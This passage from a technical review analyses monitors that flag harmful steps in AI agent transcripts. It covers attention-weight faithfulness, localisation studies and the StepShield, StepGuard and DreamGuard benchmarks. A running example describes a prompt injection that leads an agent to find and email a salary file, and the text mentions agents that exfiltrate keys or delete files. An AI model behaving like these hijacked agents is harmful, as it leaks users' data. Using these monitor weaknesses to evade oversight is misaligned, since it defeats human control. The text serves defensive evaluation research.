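Very different weights can also give the same score. If step 3 had all the weight, the run would still score 1.0.

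A fixed threshold on the attention weights won't pick out the harmful steps, because the weights sum to one in every run. Some step in a harmless ten-step run must have a weight of at least 0.1, even if the agent only opened invoices, so the weights can't show that a run contains nothing suspicious. Run length also matters, since a weight of 0.3 is three times the average in a ten-step run and eighteen times the average in a sixty-step run. And if six steps are equally harmful and get equal weights, none of them can have more than 1/6.

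Contributions avoid some of these problems, but they can mislead if a transformer mixes the steps before pooling, as in DriftNet. After mixing, the representation at position 12 of the invoice transcript may contain evidence from steps 5 to 8. The model could then give position 12 almost all of the weight and contribution, even though all the agent does at step 12 is save the summary. Splitting DART's sum into segment scores can mislead in the same way. Without mixing, though, a monitor would need another way to connect a confidential read with a later send.

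### Plausible weights and faithful weights

Weights are plausible if they fall on the steps that people labelled as risky, and faithful if they reflect what drove the model's score. They can be one without the other. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" was a strong sign of a harmless run, so a classifier might rely on it. Weights that pointed to the step containing "2026" would then be faithful but useless for finding a hijack. Weights that pointed to the step where the agent sends the salary file would be plausible but not faithful if the score depended mostly on something else. A reviewer mainly needs plausible weights, while a developer who wants to know what the monitor has learned needs faithful ones.

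Testing the plausibility of attention weights, meaning whether they point to the risky step, requires step labels. Step AUROC and average precision are computed within each harmful transcript and then averaged across transcripts. Xu and colleagues evaluate attention this way partly because the weights sum to one whatever the size of the group, which makes any single threshold hard to justify.

Testing faithfulness requires changing the transcript and scoring it again. A deletion test removes steps one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted. If the weights are faithful, the score should fall quickly. In the constructed run, deleting steps by weight raises the score from 1.0 to 3.25 and then returns it to 1.0, while deleting them by contribution lowers it from 1.0 to −0.29 and then to −0.5.

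An insertion test starts with an empty run and adds steps from most to least important. If the order is faithful, the score should be high early. The constructed run scores −0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 when steps are added in order of attention weight, and 4.0, 3.25 and 1.0 when they are added in order of contribution.

These tests should change the text that the model reads. Setting a step's pooling weight to zero isn't enough if a transformer has already copied information from that step into others. But deleting a step can leave a strange transcript. Without step 6 of the invoice run, the agent sends a file that it never looked for, and that gap might itself affect the score. Replacing the step with an ordinary one that uses the same tool, taken from a harmless run, avoids some of this problem. If the original step made the score high, the replacement should lower it.

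Another test is to copy the salary-file email into a harmless run. The score should rise, and the weight should move to the new step. A stricter test adds a cue to the training data, such as a meaningless word in one ordinary step of every harmful run. If deleting the word after training makes the score drop sharply, the model relies on that word, and faithful weights must point to the step that contains it. This gives developers a known right answer for checking faithfulness, which step labels can't provide.

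### Medical images: good detection with poor localisation

Medical imaging offers some of the best evidence on plausibility. A tissue slide may have a single label for cancer, and specialists have also outlined the tumour on some slides. The slide corresponds to a transcript, and its small square patches to steps.

*Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) compares eight existing methods with two new ones on brain scans and two sets of cancer slides. The models trained only on labels for whole scans or slides. The paper then compares each model's item values, usually its attention values before the exponential, with the item labels. The table shows some of the results on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides used for detecting breast cancer that has spread.

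| Model | Slide AUROC | Patch AUROC | Patch F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling (Ilse and colleagues) | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.766 |
| Attention pooling with smoothing | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.840 |
| TransMIL (transformer) | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.127 |
| CAMIL (transformer and neighbouring patches) | 0.984 | 0.742 | 0.479 |

CAMIL was best at classifying slides but worst of these four at ranking patches. TransMIL classified slides better than plain attention pooling, but its patch F1 was only 0.127. Its attention values were low for both tumour and healthy patches, so the threshold chosen on separate slides worked badly.

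Small changes in design can alter localisation without affecting detection. Castro-Macías and colleagues tried four versions of a transformer model, and their slide AUROCs were all between 0.984 and 0.986, too close to give a developer a reason to prefer one. Their patch AUROCs ranged from 0.754 to 0.915. Some of that spread may be noise, since the paper reports a patch AUROC of 0.789 for one version in its main results and 0.841 for the same version in its comparison of the four.

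The smoothing in their own models pulls the values of neighbouring patches together, because a tumour patch usually has other tumour patches around it. If $u$ is the list of original values, the smoothed list $g$ minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(g_i - g_j)^2 + (1 - \alpha)\sum_i (u_i - g_i)^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is positive for neighbours and zero otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, neighbour links of 1 and three items in a row, the values 0, 1, 0 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. This would suit AgentDrift's full hijacks much better than its delayed ones, whose single harmful step has harmless neighbours. Smoothing didn't help on the brain scans, where plain attention pooling did slightly better at both tasks.

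*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on CAMELYON16 and found an even wider gap. TransMIL had a slide AUC of 99.9 out of 100, but its area under the precision-recall curve for patches, a measure close to average precision, was 28.2. Plain attention pooling scored 98.7 on slides and 93.2 on patches. The patch features came from a model pretrained on tissue images, which may have made the tumour patches easier to separate than in the other study.

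So attention weights can be very plausible. In both studies, plain attention over separately encoded patches located tumours better than TransMIL, which mixes the patches first. This fits the concern that mixing harms localisation, though the two models differ in other ways. One transformer version that Castro-Macías and colleagues tried had a patch AUROC of 0.915, so a model that mixes patches can still locate tumours well.

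### Cells with known answers

In a tumour slide, the harmful patches are numerous and look different from the rest. Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues (2022), in *Oral cancer detection and interpretation*, studied a harder problem, where there may be only a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. They built an artificial version with known answers by colouring and rotating handwritten digits to resemble cells. Each of 24 imaginary patients had a large set of digits, and in positive patients 5%, 10% or 20% of these were 4s, which stood for cancer cells.

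A cruder method gives every cell its patient's label and trains an ordinary classifier on single cells. Many of those labels are wrong, since most of a cancer patient's cells are normal. Yet this method did better on average than attention pooling at both classifying patients and finding the 4s. At 5%, one version of attention pooling labelled the positive patients negative and so found no key items.

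In the artificial data, the 4s with the highest attention weights varied less in colour and rotation than those the crude method found, although neither feature had anything to do with the label. In this experiment, attention pooling did better at finding the 4s in settings where it also classified patients well.

The models were then trained on real cells from 24 people, half of whom had oral cancer. Average accuracy in classifying patients was above 75% for every method and above 90% for the crude method. For each patient that a model classified as positive, a specialist examined the 36 cells that the model ranked highest. Of these 117 sets of cells, 93 contained nothing suspicious. Reactive or abnormal cells appeared in 18% of the sets chosen by attention and 28% of those chosen by the crude method.

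Many of the top-ranked cells were normal surface cells with a distinct orange or pink colour. Koriakina and colleagues suggest that these cells happened to be more common in the cancer patients in this dataset. If so, the weights may have correctly identified the cells the model relied on, even though the link between those cells and cancer was a coincidence. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with so few patients. This dataset has few patients with many cells each, whereas most agent datasets have many short transcripts, so the success of the crude method may not carry over to them.

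### Text: whether the heaviest item supports the prediction

Researchers who study language models have argued for years about whether attention is faithful. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) trace the dispute to 2019 in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. That year, Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that an input with a large weight doesn't necessarily matter much to the prediction, and concluded that attention isn't faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the experiments were open to objection and that attention can sometimes be faithful.

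Liu and colleagues point out that both sides measured how strongly an input affects the prediction but not in which direction. Their test removes the input with the largest weight and checks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rises, the input had been lowering it, and the case counts as a violation. Step 1 of the constructed run would be a violation.

The test covered nine methods of explaining a model, across six tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering a question about an image. The table gives the share of violations for three of these methods and for random weights.

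| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Generic Attention Attribution | Not applicable | 21.2% |

In the transformers, the input with the highest attention weight opposed the answer almost as often as it would have with random weights. These results come only from questions about images. In a separate experiment on reviews, such violations became more common as the researchers added layers to simpler models, which again suggests that processing between the input and the weights matters.

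The constructed example shows why attention times gradient succeeds. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with a weight. For the linear classifier, the gradient for $a_t$ is $r_t$, so attention times gradient equals the step's contribution, $a_t r_t$. This method selects step 2, whose removal lowers the score. Generic Attention Attribution combines weights and gradients across all layers of a transformer.

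Raw attention weights still give some indication of which inputs matter, but they don't reliably show whether an input raises or lowers the score. Across inputs, the correlation between the weight and the size of the effect on the prediction was 0.41 in the simpler models and 0.36 in the transformers, against about zero for random weights. In transformers, attention times gradient had a lower correlation, at 0.13. These results could be distorted because a model may react strangely to an input with a piece missing. To limit this, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing the piece.

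### Weights that ignore the request

Xu and colleagues tested plausibility on image and text tasks in which a model gets a query and a group of items. For example, the model might have to decide whether any of several Wikipedia passages supports a claim. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for the whole group, then the AUROC for items within a group.

| Task | Gated attention | Highest item score | Attention that uses the query |
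|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 0.660 / 0.506 | 0.708 / 0.696 | 0.731 / 0.825 |
| Signatures | 0.688 / 0.533 | 0.685 / 0.738 | 0.814 / 0.993 |
| Claims and passages | 0.864 / 0.644 | 0.864 / 0.584 | 0.898 / 0.851 |

Gated attention performed close to chance at locating the right handwriting or signature. This is partly a result of the design, which calculated the weights without using the query, so they couldn't reflect which passage was relevant to it. When Xu and colleagues made the weights depend on the query, localisation improved far more than detection did.

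An agent monitor could easily have this flaw. If it encodes each step separately, its weights don't depend on what the user asked for. Encoding the user's request with every step would fix this without mixing the steps together.

The signature results also show the opposite failure, where the model finds the right signature for comparison but still gets the answer wrong. The model that used the query ranked the genuine reference signatures almost perfectly, but it was often wrong about whether the query was a forgery, and its accuracy on the whole task was only 67%. An agent monitor might similarly find the one payment in a transcript and still misjudge whether the user had authorised it.

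### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to score each step and pool the scores instead of the representations. Unlike attention weights, these scores can all be low in a harmless run. Xu and colleagues' baseline, which takes the highest item score, located items much better than gated attention on handwriting and signatures, but somewhat worse on passages. However, pooling scores can make detection less accurate. On colon tissue, Ilse and colleagues got an AUC of 0.914 by taking the highest patch score and 0.968 with attention. They also noticed that a model trained on patch scores tended to select only a few of the positive patches.

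With a linear classifier, the contributions $a_t r_t$ are available without retraining. They are safer to use than the risk values alone, because a step with a weight near zero hardly affects the training loss, so training barely constrains its risk value.

A nonlinear classifier doesn't split this neatly. An additive model solves the problem by applying the classifier to each weighted step before adding:

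$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(a_t h_t).$$

Each term is exactly what that step adds to the score. Chraki and colleagues compared an additive model with several others on artificial groups of digits. In the "adjacent pairs" task, a group is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 counts as evidence only if the group also contains a 1 or a 3. In the "four bags" task, the class depends on whether the group contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the table, localisation is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the digits that support the label.

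| Method | Pairs, detection AUC | Pairs, localisation | Four bags, detection AUC | Four bags, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 54.2 | – | 30.6 |
| Attention pooling, weights | 85.7 | 76.9 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Attention pooling, each item scored alone | 85.7 | 78.5 | 99.1 | 87.9 |
| Additive model, item scores | 81.0 | 66.7 | 97.0 | 76.4 |
| TransMIL, attention | 94.6 | 81.5 | 99.5 | 81.6 |
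| CAR-MIL, attention | 94.1 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 86.8 |

The additive model was worst at detecting adjacent pairs, as expected from the read-and-send example. Its item scores were also worse than ordinary attention weights at locating the supporting digits, although they varied a lot between training runs. Item scores show exactly what each item added to the total, but the model can still add the wrong amounts. On the CAMELYON16 slides, the additive model and attention pooling were about equal at detection and localization. Encoding each agent step with its history would help the additive model too, but a high score would then apply to the step and its history together.

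Another option is to train the attention on a few step labels. If $L$ is the set of labelled steps in a harmful transcript, training can add the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} \ln a_t,$$

which is smallest when the weight is shared equally among the labelled steps. Most transcripts would need no step labels, because the penalty applies only to those that have them. It directly rewards plausible weights. It helps faithfulness less, since a labelled step can have a high weight and still lower the score, and after mixing its representation can contain evidence from elsewhere. Castro-Macías, Chraki, Koriakina and Xu and their colleagues all kept item labels out of training, so their results don't show how many labels this would take.

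Counterfactual regularisation, the method in CAR-MIL, needs no item labels. Alongside the usual attention, it trains a second set of weights that feeds the same classifier. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{difference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}.$$

The difference term favors a second set that gives less support to the correct label, and the distance term keeps that set's attention values close to those of the first. Satisfying both terms requires shifting weight away from the few items that matter most. Comparing the two sets then shows which items support the label and which oppose it.

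In the adjacent-pairs task, this raised localisation from 76.9 to 85.7. In the four-bags task, it made no difference to finding supporting digits, and the method did better only at finding digits that counted against the label. Ordinary attention has no separate signal for those, so Chraki and colleagues reversed its weights. Running each digit alone through the ordinary model did almost as well on the measure combining both kinds of digit, at 87.7 against 89.7, and needed no new training.

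The gains on real slides were small. Patch localisation on CAMELYON16 rose from 93.2 to 94.8 with one distance measure and fell to 91.7 with another. Adding the method to TransMIL raised its score only from 28.2 to 32.6, so it didn't fix the worst case. In a deletion test, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily as Chraki and colleagues removed the items ranked most important, while the confidence of ordinary attention pooling didn't. But they ranked CAR-MIL's items by the difference between its two sets of weights and the other model's items by raw weight. Ranking the ordinary model's items by contribution would have been fairer, because in the constructed run, deleting by weight failed even though the contributions were easy to calculate.

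### An experiment on agent transcripts

None of these studies used agent transcripts. Tumour patches and handwritten digits don't depend on one another as an agent's steps do, and their order usually doesn't matter. AgentDrift would allow a direct test if its step labels were hidden during training, as in the comparison of pooling rules suggested earlier.

A researcher could train two attention-pooled monitors on the transcript labels. One would encode each step with the user's request but without the other steps. The other would add a transformer before the pooling. Training each monitor several times would show whether the weights are stable, since two training runs of the same monitor might produce versions that detect attacks equally well but weight different steps.

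To test plausibility, the researcher would rank the steps by weight, by contribution and by each step's score alone, then compare each ranking with the hidden labels. The injection point and the hijacked steps need separate results, because a monitor might give most of its weight to the planted instruction and little to the actions that follow. As with DriftNet, delayed hijacks would be the most informative cases. The comparison also needs a baseline that uses only each step's position and the length of the run.

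To test faithfulness, the researcher would replace each high-ranked step with a harmless step that uses the same tool and measure how much the score falls. Replacing randomly chosen steps would show how much editing alone changes the score. The researcher would also train the monitor a second time with a planted word, to check whether the rankings point to a cue that the monitor is known to use. AgentDrift's runs are short, so the researcher should also repeat the tests on runs lengthened with ordinary steps.

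If the weights matched the labels and swapping the steps clearly changed the score, an operator could reasonably send reviewers to the heaviest step. If swapping the steps changed the score but the weights didn't match the labels, the monitor would probably be relying on surface cues, and the developer would need better training data more than a better explanation. If the weights matched the labels but swapping the steps barely changed the score, the weights might still help reviewers on familiar attacks, but they wouldn't be sound evidence of why the monitor raised an alert.

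## StepShield and StepGuard: finding the first unsafe step in time

If a coding agent starts deleting files at step 8 of a 50-step run, a warning at step 8 gives someone a chance to stop it, while a warning at step 48 only helps explain what happened. Felicia and colleagues built StepShield because whole-run scoring gives both warnings the same score. StepShield records the first step that a monitor flags and compares it with the step where the agent went rogue, whereas HINTBench's test on cut transcripts required one verdict at one point in each run.

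### How StepShield labels the onset

The researchers collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from agents they had worked with, security databases and incident reports. In one, an agent copied secret keys to an outside server while moving data. A language model then wrote transcripts of 3 to 20 steps from these patterns. The prompt for each rogue run specified the violation and the step where it should begin, so the researchers had the label before the model wrote the transcript. Each rogue run is paired with a clean run of the same task. The revised benchmark contains 9,429 transcripts, including unpaired harmless runs.

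A second language model then picked the onset independently. Four of the researchers reviewed every disagreement and 20% of the other transcripts. Their chance-corrected agreement on the onset was high (κ = 0.82). But the first version of the paper, from January 2026, gives the same figure for two independent annotators who labelled 500 transcripts, so it's unclear whose agreement the figure measures.

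### How StepShield measures timing

Let $s$ be the onset and $d$ the first step that the monitor flags. StepShield's main measure is the early intervention rate, or EIR. In the January version, it is the share of all rogue runs $R$ that the monitor flags no later than the onset:

$$\text{EIR}_{\text{January}} = \frac{|\{\tau \in R : d \le s\}|}{|R|}.$$

A program that flags the first step of every run would get a perfect score. The revised version gives no credit for flags before the onset, and it counts only the rogue runs $D$ that the monitor flagged at some point:

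$$\text{EIR}_k = \frac{|\{\tau \in D : s \le d \le s + k\}|}{|D|}, \qquad k = 3.$$

The January version also measures the average delay and the share of tokens saved by stopping the run at the flag:

$$\text{intervention gap} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, d - s)], \qquad \text{tokens saved} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} n_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in step $i$. Flagging the first step of every run does well on these too, with a gap of zero and nearly all the tokens saved.

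The revised EIR has a different problem, because it can count a flag as early even when the flag comes after the harm. If the onset in the invoice transcript is step 6, a first flag at step 9 counts as early with $k = 3$, although the agent sent the salary file at step 8. A monitor meant to block calls would need to be scored at $k = 0$. On StepShield's 1,278 paired transcripts, a language-model judge had an EIR of 0.59 at $k = 3$ but only 0.34 at $k = 1$.

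The January paper also claims that a cheap two-stage detector would cut the cost of running agents by 75%, from $0.100 to $0.025 per run. But the detector saved 25% of the tokens, and with that saving the paper's own formula gives a cost of about $0.078.

### Similar detection, different timing

The revised paper's main results come from 216 transcripts held out from development, half of them rogue. The table compares the guard built from text patterns with three older language models. Its last column multiplies EIR by recall, which gives the share of all rogue runs flagged on time.

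| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | EIR | All rogue runs flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 0.93 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |

Each of the three models flagged 92 or 93 of the 108 rogue runs on time. The EIR of o4-mini is clearly higher than that of GPT-4.1-mini mainly because o4-mini missed more rogue runs altogether, and EIR covers only the runs a model catches. Like localisation accuracy among caught transcripts, EIR should be reported with recall.

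On these balanced data, the text patterns have an accuracy of about 54%, against 95% for GPT-4.1-mini, because they also flagged most of the clean runs. Felicia and colleagues argue that accuracy hides the difference in timing between text patterns and a language model, but here accuracy separates the two clearly, and it is recall alone that nearly hides the difference. They do prove that two monitors can have equal accuracy and opposite EIRs, using a hypothetical monitor that always flags the onset and another that always flags the last step. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common.

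The paired transcripts provide a better real example. The language-model judge had an accuracy of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.63. A hybrid detector, which used the judge only when cheaper rules were inconclusive, had an accuracy of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.62. Their EIRs were 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. However, the two versions of the paper define EIR differently but report these same values, so at least one version probably misdescribes the calculation.

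The results also differ between versions on how much history the judge should read. In the January version, the EIR was 0.60 when the judge read every earlier step and 0.59 when it read five. In the revised version, reading the full history lowers the EIR to 0.55. StepShield is therefore weak evidence on how much history to include.

Three security engineers who read 100 rogue runs step by step reached a joint EIR of 0.92, so the onset is usually recognisable. The judge's EIR fell from 0.71 on runs of up to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 or more. One reason may be that a longer run tends to have more clean steps before the onset, and the monitor loses its credit if it flags any of them.

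### StepGuard's branching transcripts

The rogue and clean transcripts in each StepShield pair share a task, but the model wrote them separately, so their wording can differ from the first step. A guard trained on these pairs could learn to tell them apart by wording rather than by unsafe behavior. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by making safe and unsafe transcripts branch from the same opening.

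Their generator, StepGen, first plans a run and marks one action, called the anchor, as the first unsafe one. It plays out the run with simulated tools. Then it keeps everything before the anchor and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it notes the risk and carries on with the task safely.

For the invoice transcript, steps 1 to 5 would be identical in all three branches. At step 6, the agent would search for the salary file, decline to search for it, or mention the suspicious line and open the next invoice. All three branches contain the attacker's text, so a guard can't label them correctly just by detecting that text. StepGen also generates a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat an action like sending email as a sign of harm.

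This design depends on anchoring at the first unsafe action. Step 5 would be too early because opening the invoice is correct in every branch. Anchoring at step 8 would put the attacker's search and the new recipient in the shared opening, so the guard would have no safe alternative to compare them with. The first unsafe action is also the earliest one that a guard should block if it checks calls before they run.

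An automatic check and a language model filter the results, but Zheng and colleagues report no human audit of the training labels. They did check 100 runs from a separate NVIDIA dataset by hand, and StepGuard judged 82% of them correctly, compared with 56% and 57% for two other agent guards. This is stronger evidence for the guard's verdicts on whole runs than for the position of each anchor.

### Safety against blocked work

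StepGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model. After training on 3,000 examples, it blocked too much, so Zheng and colleagues trained it on another 4,000 with reinforcement learning. The model gives several answers to each example, and training reinforces those that score above their average. An answer gets half a point for a correct verdict and another half if it also names the right type of risk.

Their adjustment makes the updates larger for whichever class the guard currently judges worse. If $\Delta$ is its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured from a chosen target and with small gaps ignored, the weights are

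$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda\max(\Delta, 0).$$

A further weight corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

| Training | Safe examples judged correctly | Unsafe examples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| With the adjustment | 78.4% | 86.4% |
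| With fixed weights favouring safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the adjustment raises the average of the two columns only from 81.8% to 82.4%. It mainly makes the guard block fewer safe actions but miss more unsafe ones. Changing the existing guard's alert threshold might have much the same effect without retraining, and would be a useful comparison.

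The trade-off looks better when the guard protects a running agent. On AgentDojo, the adjustment raised the share of useful tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. The next table compares the finished guard with no guard. For AgentHarm, where the user makes harmful requests, the harm columns give a score for malicious actions instead of an attack success rate.

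| Benchmark | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Useful work, no guard | Useful work, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

The paper's main result, a 77% reduction in attacks with a 2.8-point loss of useful work, is an average over only AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It excludes AgentHarm, where completion of harmless tasks fell by about a quarter.

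### Judging single actions and whole runs

Zheng and colleagues tested the same guards on three sets of complete transcripts, including ATBench and R-Judge, and on two sets of single actions with their history. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Whole runs | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
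| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 52.5% |

Accuracy on single tool calls doesn't guarantee accuracy on whole runs, or the reverse. TS-Guard, built to check single tool calls, is much weaker on whole runs. AgentDoG did better on whole runs, but a separate error analysis found that it correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples and only 26.5% of safe ones.

However, step labels can improve verdicts on whole runs. With the number of training examples held fixed, adding labelled openings of runs raised StepGuard's average accuracy on whole runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that learning about steps helps a model judge whole runs, which DriftNet's experiments had left open.

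StepGuard was also weaker than its average suggests on the single-action test built from harmful user requests. It scored 73.8%, while LlamaGuard3, an ordinary content filter, scored 82.2%. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training data raised its score by 8.3 points.

In the single-action tests, the guard receives an action and gives a verdict on it, so it doesn't have to find the unsafe step. StepGuard can identify an unsafe step when it reads a finished run, but the accuracy figures above measure only the verdict.

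### Which step is the right answer

StepGen's anchor would be step 6 of the invoice transcript. Other papers use rules that could lead to a different step.

Shang and colleagues test how agents respond to risk by cutting transcripts at two places: the risk trigger, where the agent first meets the risk, and just before the execution point, where it would act on it. In their smart-home example, the cut at the trigger tests whether the agent realises that some devices are unsafe to switch off. The later cut tests whether the agent leaves the refrigerator and the security camera on after it has fetched the list of devices.

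The 157 source runs gave 157 cuts at the trigger but only 54 separate cuts before execution, presumably because the agent often acts as soon as it meets the risk. In the invoice transcript, the trigger is step 5. The execution point is step 6 if "acting on it" means starting the attacker's task, or step 8 if it means finishing it.

*DreamGuard* labels the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if it ran, not one that merely looks sensitive or unsafe. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Only the link exposes the data. By that reasoning, the label in the invoice transcript belongs on step 8, since finding the salary file and saving a recipient don't yet leak anything.

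Under StepShield's January instructions, annotators choose the earliest step that a reasonable observer would call a clear violation. They label an ambiguous step harmless, and if a later step settles the doubt, they choose the later one. An annotator who thinks the search at step 6 might have an innocent explanation would therefore choose step 7 or 8.

| Step | What happens | What the label is good for |
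|---|---|---|
| 5 | The planted line arrives | Finding a source to distrust |
| 6 | The agent first serves the attacker | Blocking the attack as early as possible |
| 8 | The file leaves | Marking the last chance to block, and the damage |

Blocking at step 6 leaves two steps to spare, but the evidence is weaker than at step 8, where the file and the outside address appear in the same call. No single label is enough to undo the attack, because that also requires deleting the recipient saved at step 7.

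### How the label changes the score

*DreamGuard* measures timing by how often a monitor intervenes strictly before the labelled hazard. If $h$ is the hazard step and $U$ contains the unsafe runs with a timing label, its two measures are

$$\text{PHIR} = \frac{|\{\tau \in U : d < h\}|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{MAS} = \mathbb{E}[h - d \mid d < h].$$

PHIR stands for pre-hazard intervention recall and MAS for mean advance steps. The table shows whether a first flag in the invoice transcript would count as timely under each of two possible labels.

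| First flag | Revised EIR, label 6 | Revised EIR, label 8 | PHIR, label 6 | PHIR, label 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Step 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For a given label, no flag can be timely by both EIR and PHIR. Moving the label also reverses the result for the monitor that flags step 6. If the label is step 6, the flag is exactly on time by EIR but too late by PHIR. If the label is step 8, the flag comes two steps early, which EIR counts as too early and PHIR counts as timely. A flag at step 8, raised before the call runs, would keep the file from leaving, but PHIR gives it no credit under either label.

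Indiscriminate flagging also raises PHIR. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, two versions of DreamGuard with parts removed intervened before the hazard in 62% and 63% of unsafe runs, compared with 35% for the full system. But they also flagged 74% and 92% of safe runs, compared with 10%. Reporting four shares of the harmful runs would be more informative: those flagged before the agent did anything wrong, between then and the harm, after the harm, and never. That requires labels for both step 6 and step 8.

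DreamGuard's best timing result comes from SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up over several steps. It intervened before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, compared with 87.1% for the best other guard. The two guards seem to have been scored on different numbers of unsafe runs, since 96.3% fits 26 of 27 and 87.1% fits 27 of 31. The reported MAS values also can't match the metric's stated definition, because an intervention before the hazard is at least one step early, but the reported averages go as low as 0.01. The average probably includes runs without an early intervention.

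Even when people follow the same rule, they don't always choose the same step. In DreamGuard's audit, the two reviewers agreed on the exact hazard step in 88.1% of cases on AgentDojo, 84.9% on Agent Security Bench and 79.6% on ASSE-Security. They were within one step of each other in 95.1%, 92.3% and 89.6% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.1 had proposed labels beforehand, so if both reviewers saw those labels, they may have agreed more often than they would have without them.

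A detector that perfectly matched one reviewer's labels would therefore agree with the other reviewer on the exact step only about 80% of the time on ASSE-Security. The researchers settled disagreements before scoring, so every detector is scored against the same labels, but the doubtful cases are still doubtful. These cases especially affect PHIR, because moving a label by one step can make a timely intervention count as late.
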